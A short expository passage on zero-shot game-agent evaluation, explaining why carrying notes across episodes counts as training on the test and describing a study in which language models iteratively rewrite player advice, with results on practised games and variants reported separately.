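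The usual rules for zero-shot tests allow an agent to keep written notes during an episode, which do a similar job to a recurrent network's hidden state, but carrying those notes over to the next episode amounts to training on the test. Lin and colleagues openly study this kind of learning. After each round of play, a language model reviews recordings of the episodes and rewrites a page of advice for the player, and a second model rejects advice that only records details of the map. All four models they tried improved on the game they had practised, but the advice did not always help in new variants of it, so they report scores for the practised game and the variants separately.
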